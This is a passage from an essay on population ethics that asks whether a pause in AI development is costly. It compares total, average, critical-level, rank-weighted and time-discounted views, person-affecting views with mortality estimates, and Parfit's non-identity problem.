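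Research on forecasting gives him some support. The philosopher Christian Tarsney reports in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* that experts on politics and economics often forecast very badly, and that the few studies comparing short-range and long-range forecasts find that accuracy falls as the horizon lengthens. In his talk *Can we predictably improve the far future?*, Tarsney asks the audience to imagine what an educated person in the sixteenth century would have predicted about 2019, only about 500 years later.

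But some very long-run effects are easier to foresee than others. Guthmann suggested that an observer five million years ago, told that humans were coming, could not have predicted much about the future of chimpanzees. But the observer might have guessed that humans would become dominant and that there would be fewer chimpanzees. Likewise, we can know that there will be no people in a million years if humanity goes extinct, even if we can't predict what people would otherwise be doing. It is harder to know whether a civilisation that survives this danger will survive the next one.

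Tarsney built a model to test how much this uncertainty matters. Suppose somebody prevents an extinction. The benefit ends if a later disaster destroys civilisation anyway. It also ends if a replacement would eventually have appeared, such as another intelligent species on Earth or settlers from another part of the universe. Tarsney calls both kinds of event "nullifying". If they occur at an average rate of $r$ per year, the probability that the benefit is still there after $t$ years is

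$$e^{-rt}$$

and the benefit lasts for $1/r$ years on average.

This gives a simple way to correct the ten-million-year figure. Suppose the nullifying events are later disasters, their timing does not depend on the delay, and civilisation is worth the same amount each year until one occurs. One percentage point of safety is then worth a delay of roughly $0.01/r$ years, where $r$ is the annual rate of such disasters. If they happen once in a million years on average, that is 10,000 years. If they happen once in a thousand years, it is ten years, so a ten-year pause that gains one percentage point of safety would only just break even. If they happen once a century, it is a single year, and someone who expects civilisation to remain that precarious has no reason to put safety so far ahead of speed.

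Tarsney used his model to compare spending a million dollars on public health with spending it on preventing existential catastrophe. He estimated that the public health spending would provide 10,000 quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), or years of life weighted by how good they are. For preventing catastrophe, he deliberately made pessimistic assumptions, including that the money would lower the risk by only two parts in 100 trillion. If humanity spreads to other stars, preventing catastrophe does more good as long as nullifying events are rarer than about one in 7,400 years. If humanity stays in the solar system, they have to be rarer than about one in 83 million years, which Tarsney considers extremely demanding. But he also shows that this threshold depends heavily on his pessimistic assumptions. If the money lowered the risk by one part in ten billion and future civilisation were worth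 a hundred times as much per year as today's, about one event every 170 years would be rare enough, even without space settlement.

These results apply more easily to an engineered pandemic than to an AI takeover. Tarsney's imaginary donor wants the reachable universe to contain an intelligent civilisation, and a civilisation of AI systems would count. To use the model for a takeover, one would have to specify a different outcome, such as human control or good values, and ask how long that outcome would last.

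Barnett argued that preventing a takeover now might only postpone the loss of human control, in which case the benefit would be very brief by astronomical standards. Denkenberger agreed that humans would probably lose control eventually, but replied that the stakes would still be astronomical even if the probability of losing it were 99.9999999%.

Whether the stakes would justify a long delay depends on the numbers. Suppose that an AI-controlled future is half as good as a human-controlled one, and that humans who keep control now have a 1% chance of keeping it permanently. Reducing the probability of a takeover by one percentage point is then worth a delay of about 100,000 years, even if the years before humans lose control count for nothing. With Denkenberger's extreme figure, the same reduction is worth a delay of about four days. The stakes are still enormous compared with the lives of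 eight billion people, but on the total view so is the loss from a short delay.

Nobody knows the right value for such probabilities, and Tarsney argues that choosing a single one is a mistake. Suppose there is a 99% chance that civilisation, once it survives AI, will last another century on average, and a 1% chance that it will last a billion years. Its expected lifetime is then about ten million years, nearly all of which comes from the 1%. Raising the chance of surviving AI by one percentage point would add about 100,000 years of civilisation on average, while a ten-year pause would lose at most ten. Uncertainty about the future therefore usually strengthens the case for safety on the total view.

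It also means that the case may rest on outcomes that will probably never happen. A 1% chance is not especially small, but Tarsney finds that on some plausible assumptions the argument for focusing on the far future depends on minuscule probabilities of astronomical payoffs. People who refuse to base decisions on such probabilities can reasonably reject the ten-million-year figure while still accepting that more welfare is better. But if they disregard the far future, they should also disregard the galaxies and starlight that a delay would waste. They would then have to judge a pause by what it does to people living in this century and the next few.

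## Do other impersonal views make delay costly?

The impersonal calculations so far have all used the total view, but there are other ways to judge outcomes without regard to who is in them. Some philosophers instead use average welfare, count only the part of a life's welfare above some threshold, or give less weight to later welfare. Delay loses far more value on some of these views than on others.

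To compare them more easily, suppose, in a new example, that a delay lasts a century, during which ten billion people live 80 good years each instead of the 1,000 they would have had with the therapy. Everyone born later gets 1,000. There are either $10^{11}$ of these later people, about as many humans as have lived so far, or $10^{16}$, which the Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves calls a fairly conservative estimate. For now, assume the delay changes only how long people live, not how many there are.

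### Totals and averages

Let $N$ be the number of people who ever live and $\bar{w}$ their average lifetime welfare, measured in good years. Greaves, in *Population axiology*, defines the total and average views by the formulas

$$V_{\text{total}} = N\bar{w}, \qquad V_{\text{average}} = \bar{w}$$

If the future is small, the century of short lives lowers the average from 1,000 years to 916, a loss of 8.4%. If the future is vast, that century lowers the average by about eight hours. The delay causes the same percentage loss on the total view as on the average view, because with a fixed number of people the average is the total divided by a constant.

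Whether a view counts total or average welfare matters a great deal when a delay changes how many people live. In the example of Ruth, Daniel and Ida, the pause barely reduced total welfare, but it spread that welfare over three people instead of two, so the average fell from 500 to 329.

A delay might also mean fewer people, for example because stars burn out before anyone uses them. Suppose it prevents 1% of future lives, or $10^{14}$, though a century's delay would really prevent far fewer. On the total view, this loss is more than 10,000 times as bad as the century of short lives. On the average view, it isn't bad at all, because the missing people would have been exactly as well off as nearly everyone else.

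Both views have consequences that most people find hard to accept. Ten billion people with 1,000 good years each have ten trillion good years in total. Four quadrillion people whose lives each contained, on balance, a single good day would have slightly more, so the total view ranks their world as better. Parfit used the name "the repugnant conclusion" for the general claim that for any population, however well off, there is a better one in which every life is barely worth living.

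The repugnant conclusion is difficult to avoid. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion* gives an argument for it that doesn't rely on total welfare. The first step adds people with worthwhile but less good lives to a very happy population, which surely doesn't make things worse. The second gives everyone the same welfare, slightly above the new average, which improves both the average and equality. Repeating the two steps often enough produces a huge population of people whose lives are barely worthwhile.

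The average view avoids that conclusion but leads to what philosophers call the sadistic conclusion. If ten billion people have 1,000 good years each, adding another ten billion with 80 good years each lowers the average to 540. Adding 100 million miserable people instead, each with a life as bad as those 80-year lives are good, lowers it only to 989. On the average view, then, it is better to add the miserable people than the happy ones.

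### Thresholds and diminishing returns

On a *critical-level view*, a life makes the world better only if its welfare is above some threshold $\alpha$, usually positive:

$$V_{\text{critical}} = N(\bar{w} - \alpha)$$

Setting the threshold at 50 good years hardly changes the loss from a century's delay. The shortened lives still lose a total of 9.2 trillion good years, which is now 8.8% of the value of the small future. With a threshold of 100, that total is the same, but each 80-year life makes the world slightly worse, even though the person living it is glad to be alive, so it would be better if nobody were born until the therapy arrived.

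A high threshold, as Greaves explains, makes adding many people with quite good lives worse than adding a few with terrible ones. A low threshold leads to something close to the repugnant conclusion, with lives barely above the threshold rather than lives barely worth living. Parfit (2016) thought this weaker conclusion would be much less repugnant if lives at the threshold were already reasonably good, but raising the threshold that far makes the first problem worse.

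*Variable-value views* are a compromise between the total and the average. Each additional life adds something, but less and less as the population grows:

$$V_{\text{variable}} = \bar{w}\,g(N)$$

Here $g$ rises with the number of people and gradually levels off, as, for example, $g(N) = KN/(N+K)$ does with $K = 10^{11}$. The century of short lives reduces value by the same share as before, because $N$ doesn't change. But losing 1% of the people in the vast future reduces value by about one part in ten million, roughly a ninth of the loss from the short lives, whereas on the total view the missing people were by far the larger loss.

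Variable-value views of this kind avoid the repugnant conclusion, but for large populations they behave much like the average view and also imply the sadistic conclusion.

### Do the dead count towards the average?

These results change if the average includes everyone who has ever had any welfare. Tarsney and Thomas (2024), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, point out that this would include animals. They estimate that at least $6.6 \times 10^{17}$ mammals have lived since the dinosaurs died out, assuming 100 billion were alive at any time and a tenth died each year. Most were small and short-lived, so their average welfare was probably close to zero and may have been negative.

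If the average was zero, the $10^{14}$ missing people would have been far above it. Losing them is then more than 10,000 times as bad on the average view as the century of short lives, almost exactly the same ratio as on the total view. Tarsney and Thomas prove more generally that if the population a choice leaves unaffected is large enough, average and variable-value views rank the options as a critical-level view would, with the threshold set at that population's average welfare.

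Whether the population is large enough depends on how much animals count. If they count in proportion to their lifespan and their number of cortical neurons, Tarsney and Thomas's lower bound shrinks to the equivalent of about $10^{13}$ people. Losing the missing people is then only about 11 times as bad as the short lives.

The same uncertainty affects what safety is worth on the average view. In one of their illustrations, a future of $10^{17}$ people would be twice as well off as the present generation, and the risk of losing it is 50%. With no past population, lowering that risk by one in a billion justifies giving up two billionths of the present generation's welfare. With $10^{20}$ past animals at zero welfare, the same reduction justifies giving up 2%.

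A defender of the average view could ignore the past and average only over those whom present choices can affect. Tarsney and Thomas object that people deciding at different times would then use different averages. Even with the same theory and information, they could end up with an outcome they all consider worse than another they could have had. It is also hard to explain why a choice that makes the world as a whole worse should be good because it raises the average from now on.

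On one egalitarian view that Tarsney and Thomas discuss, the century of short lives is a catastrophe however many people come later. The economists Asheim and Zuber rank everyone from worst off to best off, and give each person slightly less weight than the one before:

$$V_{\text{rank}} = \sum_{k=1}^{N} \beta^k w_k, \qquad 0 < \beta < 1$$

where $w_k$ is the welfare of the person in position $k$. The people who got only 80 years come first. If the weight halves with every billion people, those ten billion have 99.9% of it, and the delay destroys about 92% of the value of history, whether the future is small or vast. The view is just as impersonal as the total view, since it makes no difference who the worst-off people are.

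It also has the odd implication that, with a large enough past population, adding one excellent life just short of the best existing lives could make the world so much worse that no number of even better lives could make up for it. Tarsney and Thomas say this "seems crazy to us".

Theodore Sider described a view with the order reversed, so that the best-off people get the most weight. On that view, a century's delay makes the outcome almost no worse, because the short-lived people get the least weight. The view avoids both the repugnant and the sadistic conclusions, and Sider offered it only to show that this was possible. But it also implies that taking welfare from the worse off and giving it to the better off is an improvement.

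### Is later welfare worth less?

Economists usually give less weight to benefits that come later, for two reasons that are easy to confuse. If people will be richer in future, an extra pound will do them less good than it would do us. That is a reason to discount money, and it leaves open whether a year of healthy life is worth less in 2045 than in 2035. *Pure time preference* means counting welfare itself for less because it comes later. If its weight falls at a constant rate $\delta$ per year, the value of a future in which humanity enjoys welfare $v(t)$ at time $t$ is

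$$V = \int_0^\infty e^{-\delta t}\,v(t)\,dt$$

and postponing a benefit by $d$ years multiplies its value by $e^{-\delta d}$.

At a discount rate of 3% a year, a ten-year delay loses about 26% of the value of whatever it postpones, and at 1.5% it loses about 14%. These figures don't depend on how large the future is. Without discounting, the loss was about one part in 100 million.

A rate of 3% is high for pure time preference. The British government's 2003 guidance on public spending used 1.5%, and the climate economist William Nordhaus used 1%. Nicholas Stern's review of the economics of climate change used 0.1%, at which a ten-year delay loses only 1% of the value. Beard and Kaczmarek explain in *Existential Risk, Astronomical Waste, and the Reasonableness of a Pure Time Preference* that Stern's rate stood for the chance each year that humanity would go extinct and leave nobody to benefit,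 rather than a preference for earlier welfare.

Discounting also shrinks the therapy's benefits. At 3%, a life of 1,000 good years beginning today is worth about 33 years, and a life of 80 good years is worth about 30. At that rate, the people in the century example lose only 9% of the value of their lives, rather than the 92% they lose without discounting. So when the rate is high, delay removes a large fraction of a small benefit.

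Bostrom's conclusion can survive some discounting, as he suggested in 2003, but only if the rate is tiny. At 3% a year, and if survival is otherwise nearly certain, a one-percentage-point gain in safety justifies about four months of delay, compared with ten million years without discounting.

The basic argument against pure time preference is impartiality. Curing a headache does someone as much good in one year as in another. The economist Frank Ramsey, whose 1928 paper is the origin of modern discounting theory, called discounting for time alone "ethically indefensible" and blamed it on "the weakness of the imagination". Tyler Cowen added that it can conflict with what is better for people. If Sarah would have a slightly better life in the next century than in this one, and nobody else would be affected, it seems better that she live later, but a high enough discount rate ranks the later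 life as worse. Discounting also gives absurd results over long periods. At 3% a year, one life today outweighs ten trillion lives a thousand years from now.

On the other side, Kenneth Arrow calculated that without pure time preference, and on some plausible assumptions, we would have to save more than two thirds of our income for descendants who will be richer than us. Many philosophers accept that this would be too much to ask, but say this shows a limit on our obligations, not that later welfare is less valuable.

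Another defence of pure time preference appeals to kinship. In *‘The only ethical argument for positive 𝛿’?*, Mogensen asks whether each generation may care more about its children than about remote descendants, as parents may favour their own child. Stern thought this was the only ethical argument for pure time preference with "some traction". But it supports discounting by generation rather than by year, so it gives no reason to count Daniel's therapy for less if he gets it in 2045 instead of 2035.

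Beard and Kaczmarek defend pure time preference partly on grounds of kinship and equality, yet they consider it absurd to say that present welfare is simply more valuable than future welfare. Their case is about how much people at one time should care about people at another, so someone could accept all of it and still deny that the 2045 outcome is impersonally worse by 26%. They argue from equality that later people will probably be better off than we are. In the century example, that is a reason to worry more about delay, because the people who lose out get 80 years while everyone after them gets 1,000.

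### Valuing humanity itself

Some philosophers want humanity to survive for reasons that have little to do with how much welfare the future contains. Frick (2017), in *On the survival of humanity*, contrasts maximising the number of happy lives with responding to humanity's "final value", its value for its own sake. Scheffler (2018), in *Why Worry About Future Generations?*, bases much of our concern for the future on attachments we already have and on a conservative disposition to preserve what we value. In Boston Review's *Death and the Afterlife*, he had argued earlier that humanity's survival matters more to us, in one sense, than our own. If we knew that humanity was about to disappear, we would find it much harder to treat anything else as important.

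If only survival matters, a safe delay makes nothing worse, because humanity gets through the century in the example however long people live. Scheffler also wants future generations to live in conditions that allow them to flourish, but 80 good years seem to be enough for that. These ideas are more plausible as additions to a theory of welfare than as replacements for one, since a person can love humanity and still mind that Ruth dies in 2040. If her death counts too, the delay does make things worse.

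It is also unclear what has to survive. According to *‘Humanity’*, Frick raises this question at the end of his paper but does not answer it. *‘Humanity’* adds that people often seem to think of humanity as a kind of corporate body, separate from its members. A population of thousand-year-olds who had hardly any children might preserve humanity in that sense while nearly ending the succession of generations that Scheffler values.

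Greaves makes a different objection, that Scheffler mostly describes how people already care about the future. Someone who asked why we should worry about future generations may now ask why we should love humanity, and she doesn't think the two questions are very different.

The table gives the loss on each view as a share of the value at stake, leaving out past people and animals. The last column assumes that the delay shortens nobody's life but means that the last 1% of people in the vast future never exist.

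| View | Century of short lives, small future | Century of short lives, vast future | 1% fewer people in the vast future |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 8.4% | about 1 part in a million | 1% |
| Average | 8.4% | about 1 part in a million | nothing |
| Critical-level, threshold of 50 good years | 8.8% | about 1 part in a million | 1% |
| Variable-value, $K = 10^{11}$ | 8.4% | about 1 part in a million | about 1 part in 10 million |
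| Rank-weighted, worst off first | 92% | 92% | almost nothing |
| Time discounting at 3% a year | 9% of each shortened life | 9% of each shortened life | almost nothing |
| Survival of humanity only | nothing | nothing | nothing |

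## What does a delay cost the people alive now?

Whether Ruth or Ida gets the long life makes no difference on an impersonal view, but it matters a great deal if only people alive now count. On the latter view, the loss from a delay depends on how many of these people die before the benefits arrive and how much each would have gained. Bostrom considered this question at the end of his 2003 paper, after arguing that safety matters far more than speed on the total view.

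### Will anyone now living see the benefits?

He considered a form of utilitarianism on which we have obligations mainly to people who exist now or will exist later. In practice the later people make no difference, because almost any choice that affects the far future also changes who is born. Extinction is then bad only because of what it does to past and current lives, and the trillions of lives that would never begin don't count against it.

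Suppose that nobody now alive will survive long enough to use much of the energy and matter in space. Extinction would then take about 40 years of life from each living person on average, or 240 billion years in total for the six billion people alive in 2003. Bostrom called this a large disaster, but "in the same big ballpark" as poverty, hunger and disease. Preventing extinction would be very important but would not automatically come first, and a donor would have to work out where her own help did the most good. Speed would not be especially urgent, because benefits would come too late for the people alive now, the only people who count here, whether they arrived in 500 years or 510.

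But Bostrom doubted that anyone could be so sure of missing the benefits. Several well-known technologists expected superintelligent machines or a cure for ageing within a few decades. Technological forecasts are often wrong, so he thought people shouldn't be too confident that these would fail. He thought it unreasonable to put the chance of benefiting below about 1%, and 1% of an astronomically large gain could still be astronomical.

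The gain is that large only if extra resources and extra life keep their value to a person. Money seems to lose its value quickly once someone's basic needs are met, and Bostrom noted that Bill Gates did not seem dramatically better off than many people of modest means. But a very advanced civilisation might be better at turning resources into welfare, because it could expand people's mental powers and let them live as long as they liked, perhaps for billions of subjective years. He saw no clear reason why greater mental powers or longer life must lose their value beyond some point.

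A little arithmetic shows how much depends on this. Let $L$ be the value to one person of living to enjoy that future, measured in ordinary years of life. A 1% chance of it is worth more than the 40 years that person already expects if

$$0.01 \times L > 40, \qquad \text{so} \qquad L > 4{,}000$$

If a billion years of life keep their full value, the 1% chance is worth ten million years, so the 40 ordinary years hardly matter. The chance is worth only ten years if everything after the first thousand years is worthless.

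The 1% also has to account for whether a person who lives to see humanity settle the stars would get a share of them and find a way to turn it into a billion good years. Each extra condition lowers the probability. But if the value of a life has no ceiling, even a one-in-a-million chance of a billion good years would be worth a thousand good years. Anyone who distrusts Tarsney's tiny chances of enormous benefits should distrust this argument too.

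Anyone who accepts the person-affecting view has to consider two dangers to people alive now. A catastrophe could kill everyone, or people could die of old age before the benefits arrive. Bostrom concluded that a person-affecting utilitarian has to weigh these dangers against each other and can't simply put safety first. The result depends on how risky the technology is and how quickly it becomes safer.

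For people alive now, delay matters mainly in medicine. They need a treatment for ageing within their natural lifetimes, but once they have it, they lose little by waiting for space settlement.

Bostrom's 2026 paper assumes that superintelligence, if it goes well, would lower everyone's *mortality hazard*, the chance per year that a living person dies, to that of healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries. That is about 0.07% a year, which gives an average of 1/0.0007, or roughly 1,400 more years. A 1% chance of 1,400 years would be worth only 14 years, so this argument, unlike his earlier one, depends on the therapy being fairly likely. The 1,400-year figure also assumes that everyone is as safe as people in rich countries. In the United Nations life tables published on the website GeoRank, 20-year-olds worldwide have a yearly risk of 0.13%, which would mean about 770 more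 years.

### Deaths during a ten-year pause

About 170,000 people die every day, by Bostrom's figure. That is 62 million a year, or roughly 0.75% of the world's population. The number is rising because the population is growing and getting older. Ritchie and Mathieu (2023), in *How many people die and how many are born each year?*, give 63 million deaths for 2025, and the UN projections in Statistics Times (2025) put the number at 73.7 million for 2035.

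Barnett used similar numbers to estimate the harm from a ten-year pause. He assumed that medicine developed with AI could have prevented an average of 68 million deaths a year, for a total of 680 million, or 8.3% of the number of people now alive. His count of deaths is about right, since the UN projections for 2026 to 2035 add up to 685 million.

This figure somewhat overstates how many living people would die because of the pause. Some of those who die in the next ten years have not been born yet. At today's rates of infant and child mortality, they account for roughly 45 million of the deaths, which leaves about 640 million people, or 7.7% of those now alive. Even with the therapy, about 58 million of today's people would die within ten years at a mortality hazard of 0.07%, and about 107 million would at 0.13%. Subtracting both groups leaves a loss of between 6% and 7% of the people now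 alive, which is still more than 500 million people.

The risk varies widely by age. The table below combines GeoRank's 2026 death rates with the number of people in each age group from Visic's *Population Pyramids for the World and 195 Countries*. It shows the share of each group that would die within a given time if death rates stayed as they are.

| Age in 2026 | Number of people | Die within 1 year | Within 10 years | Within 30 years | Within 100 years |
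|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 20 | 2.67 billion | 0.1% | 1% | 4% | over 99% |
| 20–39 | 2.43 billion | 0.2% | 2% | 12% | practically all |
| 40–59 | 1.94 billion | 0.5% | 7% | 46% | all |
| 60–79 | 1.09 billion | 2% | 30% | 94% | all |
| 80 and over | 0.17 billion | 10% | 80% | practically all | all |
| Everyone | 8.30 billion | 0.7% | 8% | 30% | over 99% |

People aged 60 or over make up 15% of the population but about two thirds of those who would die within ten years. A teenager could treat a ten-year pause as an inconvenience, but someone aged 85 has about a four in five chance of dying before it ends and so missing the therapy.

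Death rates will probably fall, so the table slightly overstates the losses. UN projections provide a check. According to *How many children under 5 worldwide?*, there will be 3.25 billion people under 25 in 2050, all born after the middle of 2025. The birth figures in Statistics Times imply a total population of about 9.66 billion that year. The other 6.4 billion must be survivors of the 8.2 billion people alive in 2025, so 22% of that group will have died. The table's method gives 24% for the same length of time.

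### Why the cost stops growing

More of the people alive now would die in the second ten years of a delay than in the first, because the large generations who are now young or middle-aged will be getting old. If death rates at each age stay constant, 8% of today's people will die in the first decade, 10% in the second and 12% in the third. The share peaks at about 14% per decade roughly 50 years from now, then falls because so few of them are left.

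In the example of the therapy that a pause delays from 2035 to 2045, the people who lose it are those who die between those dates, not those who die in the next ten years. About 10% of the people now alive will die between those dates.

To see what happens with longer delays, suppose that the therapy is ready today. Let $S(d)$ be the share of today's people who are still alive after $d$ years, and let $B$ be the value of the therapy to each person. If we ignore the smaller loss to survivors, who spend the delay in worse health than they could have had, the average loss per person is

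$$\text{loss}(d) = B\,\bigl(1 - S(d)\bigr)$$

The loss reaches its maximum, $B$, when the last of today's people dies and $S(d)$ falls to zero. Almost everyone now alive will be dead within 100 years, and a delay of 125 years should outlast even the longest-lived of today's babies. Neither a 300-year delay nor a permanent ban would increase the loss further.

On the total view with a fixed end date, the loss keeps growing in proportion to the delay. The table compares the two, again assuming the future would otherwise hold a billion years of steady value.

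| Length of delay | Share of today's people who die before it ends | Further share who die if it lasts ten years longer | Share of all future value lost, total view |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 8% | 10% | 1 in 100 million |
| 30 years | 30% | 13% | 1 in 33 million |
| 50 years | 57% | 14% | 1 in 20 million |
| 100 years | over 99% | almost none | 1 in 10 million |
| 125 years | all | none | 1 in 8 million |
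| 300 years | all | none | 1 in 3.3 million |

Someone who cares only about people alive now therefore has a strong objection to a 50-year delay but hardly any further objection to extending a 125-year delay to 300 years. This is hard to accept, because the people alive in 2151 would lose as much from another ten years of waiting as we would now. On the total view, the extra 175 years are as bad as any other 175 years of delay.

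### How much is a very long life worth?

If 8% of people alive today each lose 1,400 years, the average loss is about 110 years per person. But the loss falls mainly on several hundred million people, who lose everything the therapy would have given them, while most people lose little.

In these figures, a person's thousandth year is worth as much as their fiftieth. Bostrom discusses an opposing view he calls the "full cup", on which a person is like a cup that life fills in about 70 years. On this view, dying before then is bad, but living much longer makes a person hardly any better off. This resembles the "fair innings" argument in medical ethics that people who haven't yet had a normal lifespan have a stronger claim to treatment. But fair innings is about how people fare compared with each other. If living to 500 became normal, a fair innings would presumably become 500 years, but the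 cup would still be full at about 70.

The full-cup view removes nearly all of the loss in length of life. About three in five of the people who would die in the next ten years will already have reached 70, and on this view they lose almost nothing by not living longer. If Ruth is 80 when she dies in 2040, her loss of 496 years of welfare almost disappears. People who die before 70 lose only the years they would have lived up to that age. At the death rates in the first table, those years total about five billion, or seven months for each living person instead of 110 years. Most of the remaining loss falls on people who die young. A delay would also do harm by postponing better health before 70.

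Bostrom thinks the view seems plausible because people confuse age with what usually comes with it. Old people today often have several illnesses at once, along with pain, loneliness and the sense of being a burden, so more years like that may understandably hold little appeal. A therapy that restored youthful health would remove much of this, and if friends and family had it too, an 80-year-old could have as much to look forward to as a child.

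He also cites a 1998 study of hospital patients aged 80 or over. More than two thirds of them would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. People answering on their behalf thought the patients would give up more. A year later, the survivors were willing to give up even less time.

This is good evidence that life doesn't stop being valuable at 70, even for people who are seriously ill. But the patients were thinking about a year in the near future, so their answers provide little evidence about whether a four-hundredth year would be worth as much as an eightieth. Someone could agree with Bostrom about the hospital patients and still expect to run out of new things to care about after a few centuries.

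A middle position is that each extra year is worth somewhat less than the one before. In some of his calculations, Bostrom uses a curve of this kind, with a steepness typical of studies in health economics. The value of $x$ more years is then proportional to $x^{0.74}$, and 1,400 years are worth

$$\left(\frac{1400}{40}\right)^{0.74} \approx 14$$

times as much as 40 years, instead of 35 times as much. That reduces the loss from a delay by more than half, but leaves it far larger than on the full-cup view. Nobody has lived long enough to tell us whether the curve keeps the same shape for centuries. For a reader who considers only people now alive, this uncertainty matters much more than whether a pause would cost 500 million lives or 680 million.

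### Therapies without AI, and therapies for some

All these estimates assume that the therapy depends on advanced AI. If ordinary research would eventually produce it anyway, delaying AI does harm only until then. Suppose AI would bring the therapy in 2035 and ordinary research in 2060. A ten-year pause would still delay the therapy by ten years, but a 50-year pause would delay it by only 25. A permanent ban would also delay it by 25 years, and the people who die between 2035 and 2060, a little over a quarter of those now alive, would miss it.

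Bostrom accepts that such a breakthrough could come from ordinary research or weaker AI systems, and he finds it more plausible if superintelligence is still several decades away. Even partial success would make waiting less risky. In one of his examples, medicine slows age-related decline by 90% within five years, and waiting 50 years then carries less risk of death than waiting ten years does now.

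The UN projects that global life expectancy will rise from 73.3 years in 2024 to 77.4 in 2054, according to Population Matters' *Reproductive rights and the UN's 2024 population projections* (2024). That gain is less than two months a year, compared with more than four months a year between 1950 and 2026, according to GeoRank's figures. Population forecasters mostly extend past trends, so their projections are poor evidence about whether someone will find a treatment for ageing. They do suggest that without such a discovery, people now alive can expect medical progress to give them a few extra years rather than centuries.

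Barnett's total also assumes that everyone in the world would get the therapy as soon as it existed. If only half of those who died during the pause would have had access to it, the total would be half as large.

Past progress in health has spread slowly. GeoRank gives Africa a life expectancy of 64.8 years in 2026, a level Europe had reached by 1953. If the therapy also took 73 years to reach Africa, most Africans now alive would die before it came, with or without a pause. That lag is probably too pessimistic, because Africa's lower life expectancy reflects poverty and infectious disease as well as a lack of medicines, and a single drug can spread much faster than general good health. But even with a lag of 20 or 30 years, many of the deaths in Barnett's total would happen without the pause.

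With equal access, Africans might still lose less than Europeans, because they are much younger. Bostrom writes that people in poor countries have fewer years left on average than people in rich ones, even after allowing for their younger populations. The UN's figures for these two continents suggest the opposite. Visic reports that half of all Africans are under 19.5, and someone of that age can expect at least 45 more years. The median European is 43 and can expect about 40. Old people in rich countries therefore have the most to lose from a ten-year pause, since they would have been among the first to get the therapy and are the least able to wait for it.

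## Are people born during the delay made worse off by it?

Those estimates count only people who are alive now, but some people would be born and die during a long enough pause. Suppose governments halt AI development in 2030 and the therapy arrives in 2135, a century later than it otherwise would have. Nina is born in 2045, lives 85 mostly good years and dies in 2130. A child born in 2045 without the pause could have expected about 1,000 good years. The pause seems to have deprived Nina of about 915 years of life.

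In "The Non-Identity Problem", a chapter of *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit explained why claims like this are usually mistaken. Without the pause, Nina would almost certainly never have existed.

### How a policy changes who is born

Each of us grew from one particular egg and one sperm out of millions. If Nina's parents had waited a few months to conceive, they would have had a different child. Parfit points out that if our parents had chosen different spouses, none of us would have existed. To avoid controversy, he claims only that you would never have existed if your parents had not conceived you within a month of the time they did.

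A month is a very cautious figure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* points out that even a split second's delay in conception would probably let a different sperm reach the egg.

Large policies change these timings because they affect where people work, whom they meet and when they go to bed. Parfit considers two economic policies that lead to slightly different standards of living. The share of people who owe their existence to the chosen policy grows steadily, "like ripples in a pool", and after one or two centuries everybody in the community owes their existence to it. He asks how many of us could claim that we would have been born even if nobody had invented railways and motor cars.

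A pause in AI would probably change who is born much faster than that. From 2030, some people would keep jobs that AI would have taken, and investors would put their money elsewhere. If conceiving a few seconds earlier or later is enough to change which child a couple has, most conceptions might be different within a few years. After 2035 the two futures would differ even more, because without the pause nobody would grow frail. People might start families at 70, and death would separate far fewer couples. Nina is therefore extremely unlikely to be born in both futures.

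### Worse lives, but nobody worse off

In Parfit's best-known example, Depletion, a community can conserve certain resources or use them up. If it uses them up, the quality of life is slightly higher for two centuries than it would have been under conservation, then much lower for many centuries. The people born in those later centuries still have lives worth living, and they would not have existed if the community had conserved. Depletion is worse for them only if a worthwhile life is worse than never existing, which is hard to believe. If bringing someone into existence can benefit that person, Depletion benefits them.

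So millions of people live much worse than people could have lived, yet none of them is worse off than they would otherwise have been. Most of us still think there is something bad about Depletion. But this is hard to explain if we also believe that "what is bad must be bad for someone", the thought behind person-affecting views. Parfit calls the need to explain it the non-identity problem.

Nina is in the same position as the people who live after Depletion. The therapy is a forfeited benefit for her, since it comes after her death, but the pause did not deprive her of it. The pause is still worse for Ruth and many others alive today, who die while waiting, but Nina's short life doesn't add to that loss.

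The phrase "the children of the 2040s" refers to different children depending on whether the pause happens. So even if the children of the 2040s would live 85 years with the pause and 1,000 without it, this doesn't show that the pause is worse for any of them. Parfit compares this ambiguity to saying that a general always makes his side the winning side, which could be true because he wins battles or because he changes sides whenever he is about to lose.

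A few philosophers reject the claim about identity. Wolf argues in *Do Future Persons Presently Have Alternate Possible Identities?* that our criteria for identifying the same person across different possible histories are too vague to support such fine distinctions. On his looser account, the same child could have been born healthy or with a genetic impairment. This is most plausible when a couple might have conceived slightly earlier or later, and much less plausible for Nina, whose parents might never have met without the pause.

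Others reply that in 2029 the chance that Nina in particular would ever exist was minute, with or without a pause, so we can hardly say that the pause improved it, though it did shorten the life she would have if she existed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this kind of reply works for only some of the cases that raise the problem. Someone who counts Nina's loss from a pause in this way has also moved away from the narrow view and most of the way to the total view. If we multiply each possible person's chance of existing by the welfare they would then have, and add up the results, we get expected total welfare.

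### People who would have existed anyway

Some people born during the pause are *necessary people*, meaning people who exist whichever of the available options is chosen. In a footnote to his 2003 paper, Bostrom gave this shuffling of sperm and eggs as his reason for setting future people aside, but he made one exception, for fetuses and fertilised eggs. About 130 million children are born each year, so at any time nearly 100 million have been conceived but not yet born. If one of them were born in 2030, just after the pause began, and died of old age in 2115, that person would have lost centuries of life just as surely as Ruth.

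A child conceived a few days after the pause was announced, before it had changed anything in the parents' lives, would have been born anyway and so would be made worse off by it. This is true even though the child did not exist when governments made the decision. In Parfit's example, if I leave broken glass in a wood and it cuts a child a hundred years later, I have harmed that child. Parents in a remote village might go on having the same children they would have had without the pause for longer than parents whose jobs depend on AI. But nobody could ever find out which children these were, so a woman born in 2032 would never know whether the pause had deprived her of centuries of life or whether she would not have existed without it.

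On the narrow person-affecting view, the case for speed can rest only on the interests of people who are already alive or will be very soon. A longer pause adds almost nobody to this group, which is why the loss in the previous calculations stopped growing once everyone alive today had died.

That holds if governments decide only once. Suppose instead that they decide every ten years whether to renew the pause. In 2070 Nina is 25, and she exists whatever they decide. Lifting the pause that year would bring the therapy by 2075, when she is 30, so renewing the pause deprives her of centuries of life. On the narrow view, a single decision to pause for a century therefore harms far fewer people than ten successive decisions to pause for a decade, even if the same people live and die on the same dates. A defender of the view could reply that governments can always repeal a pause, so in practice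 they never stop deciding. But this gives Nina a complaint only against the governments of her own lifetime, not against the one that started the pause.

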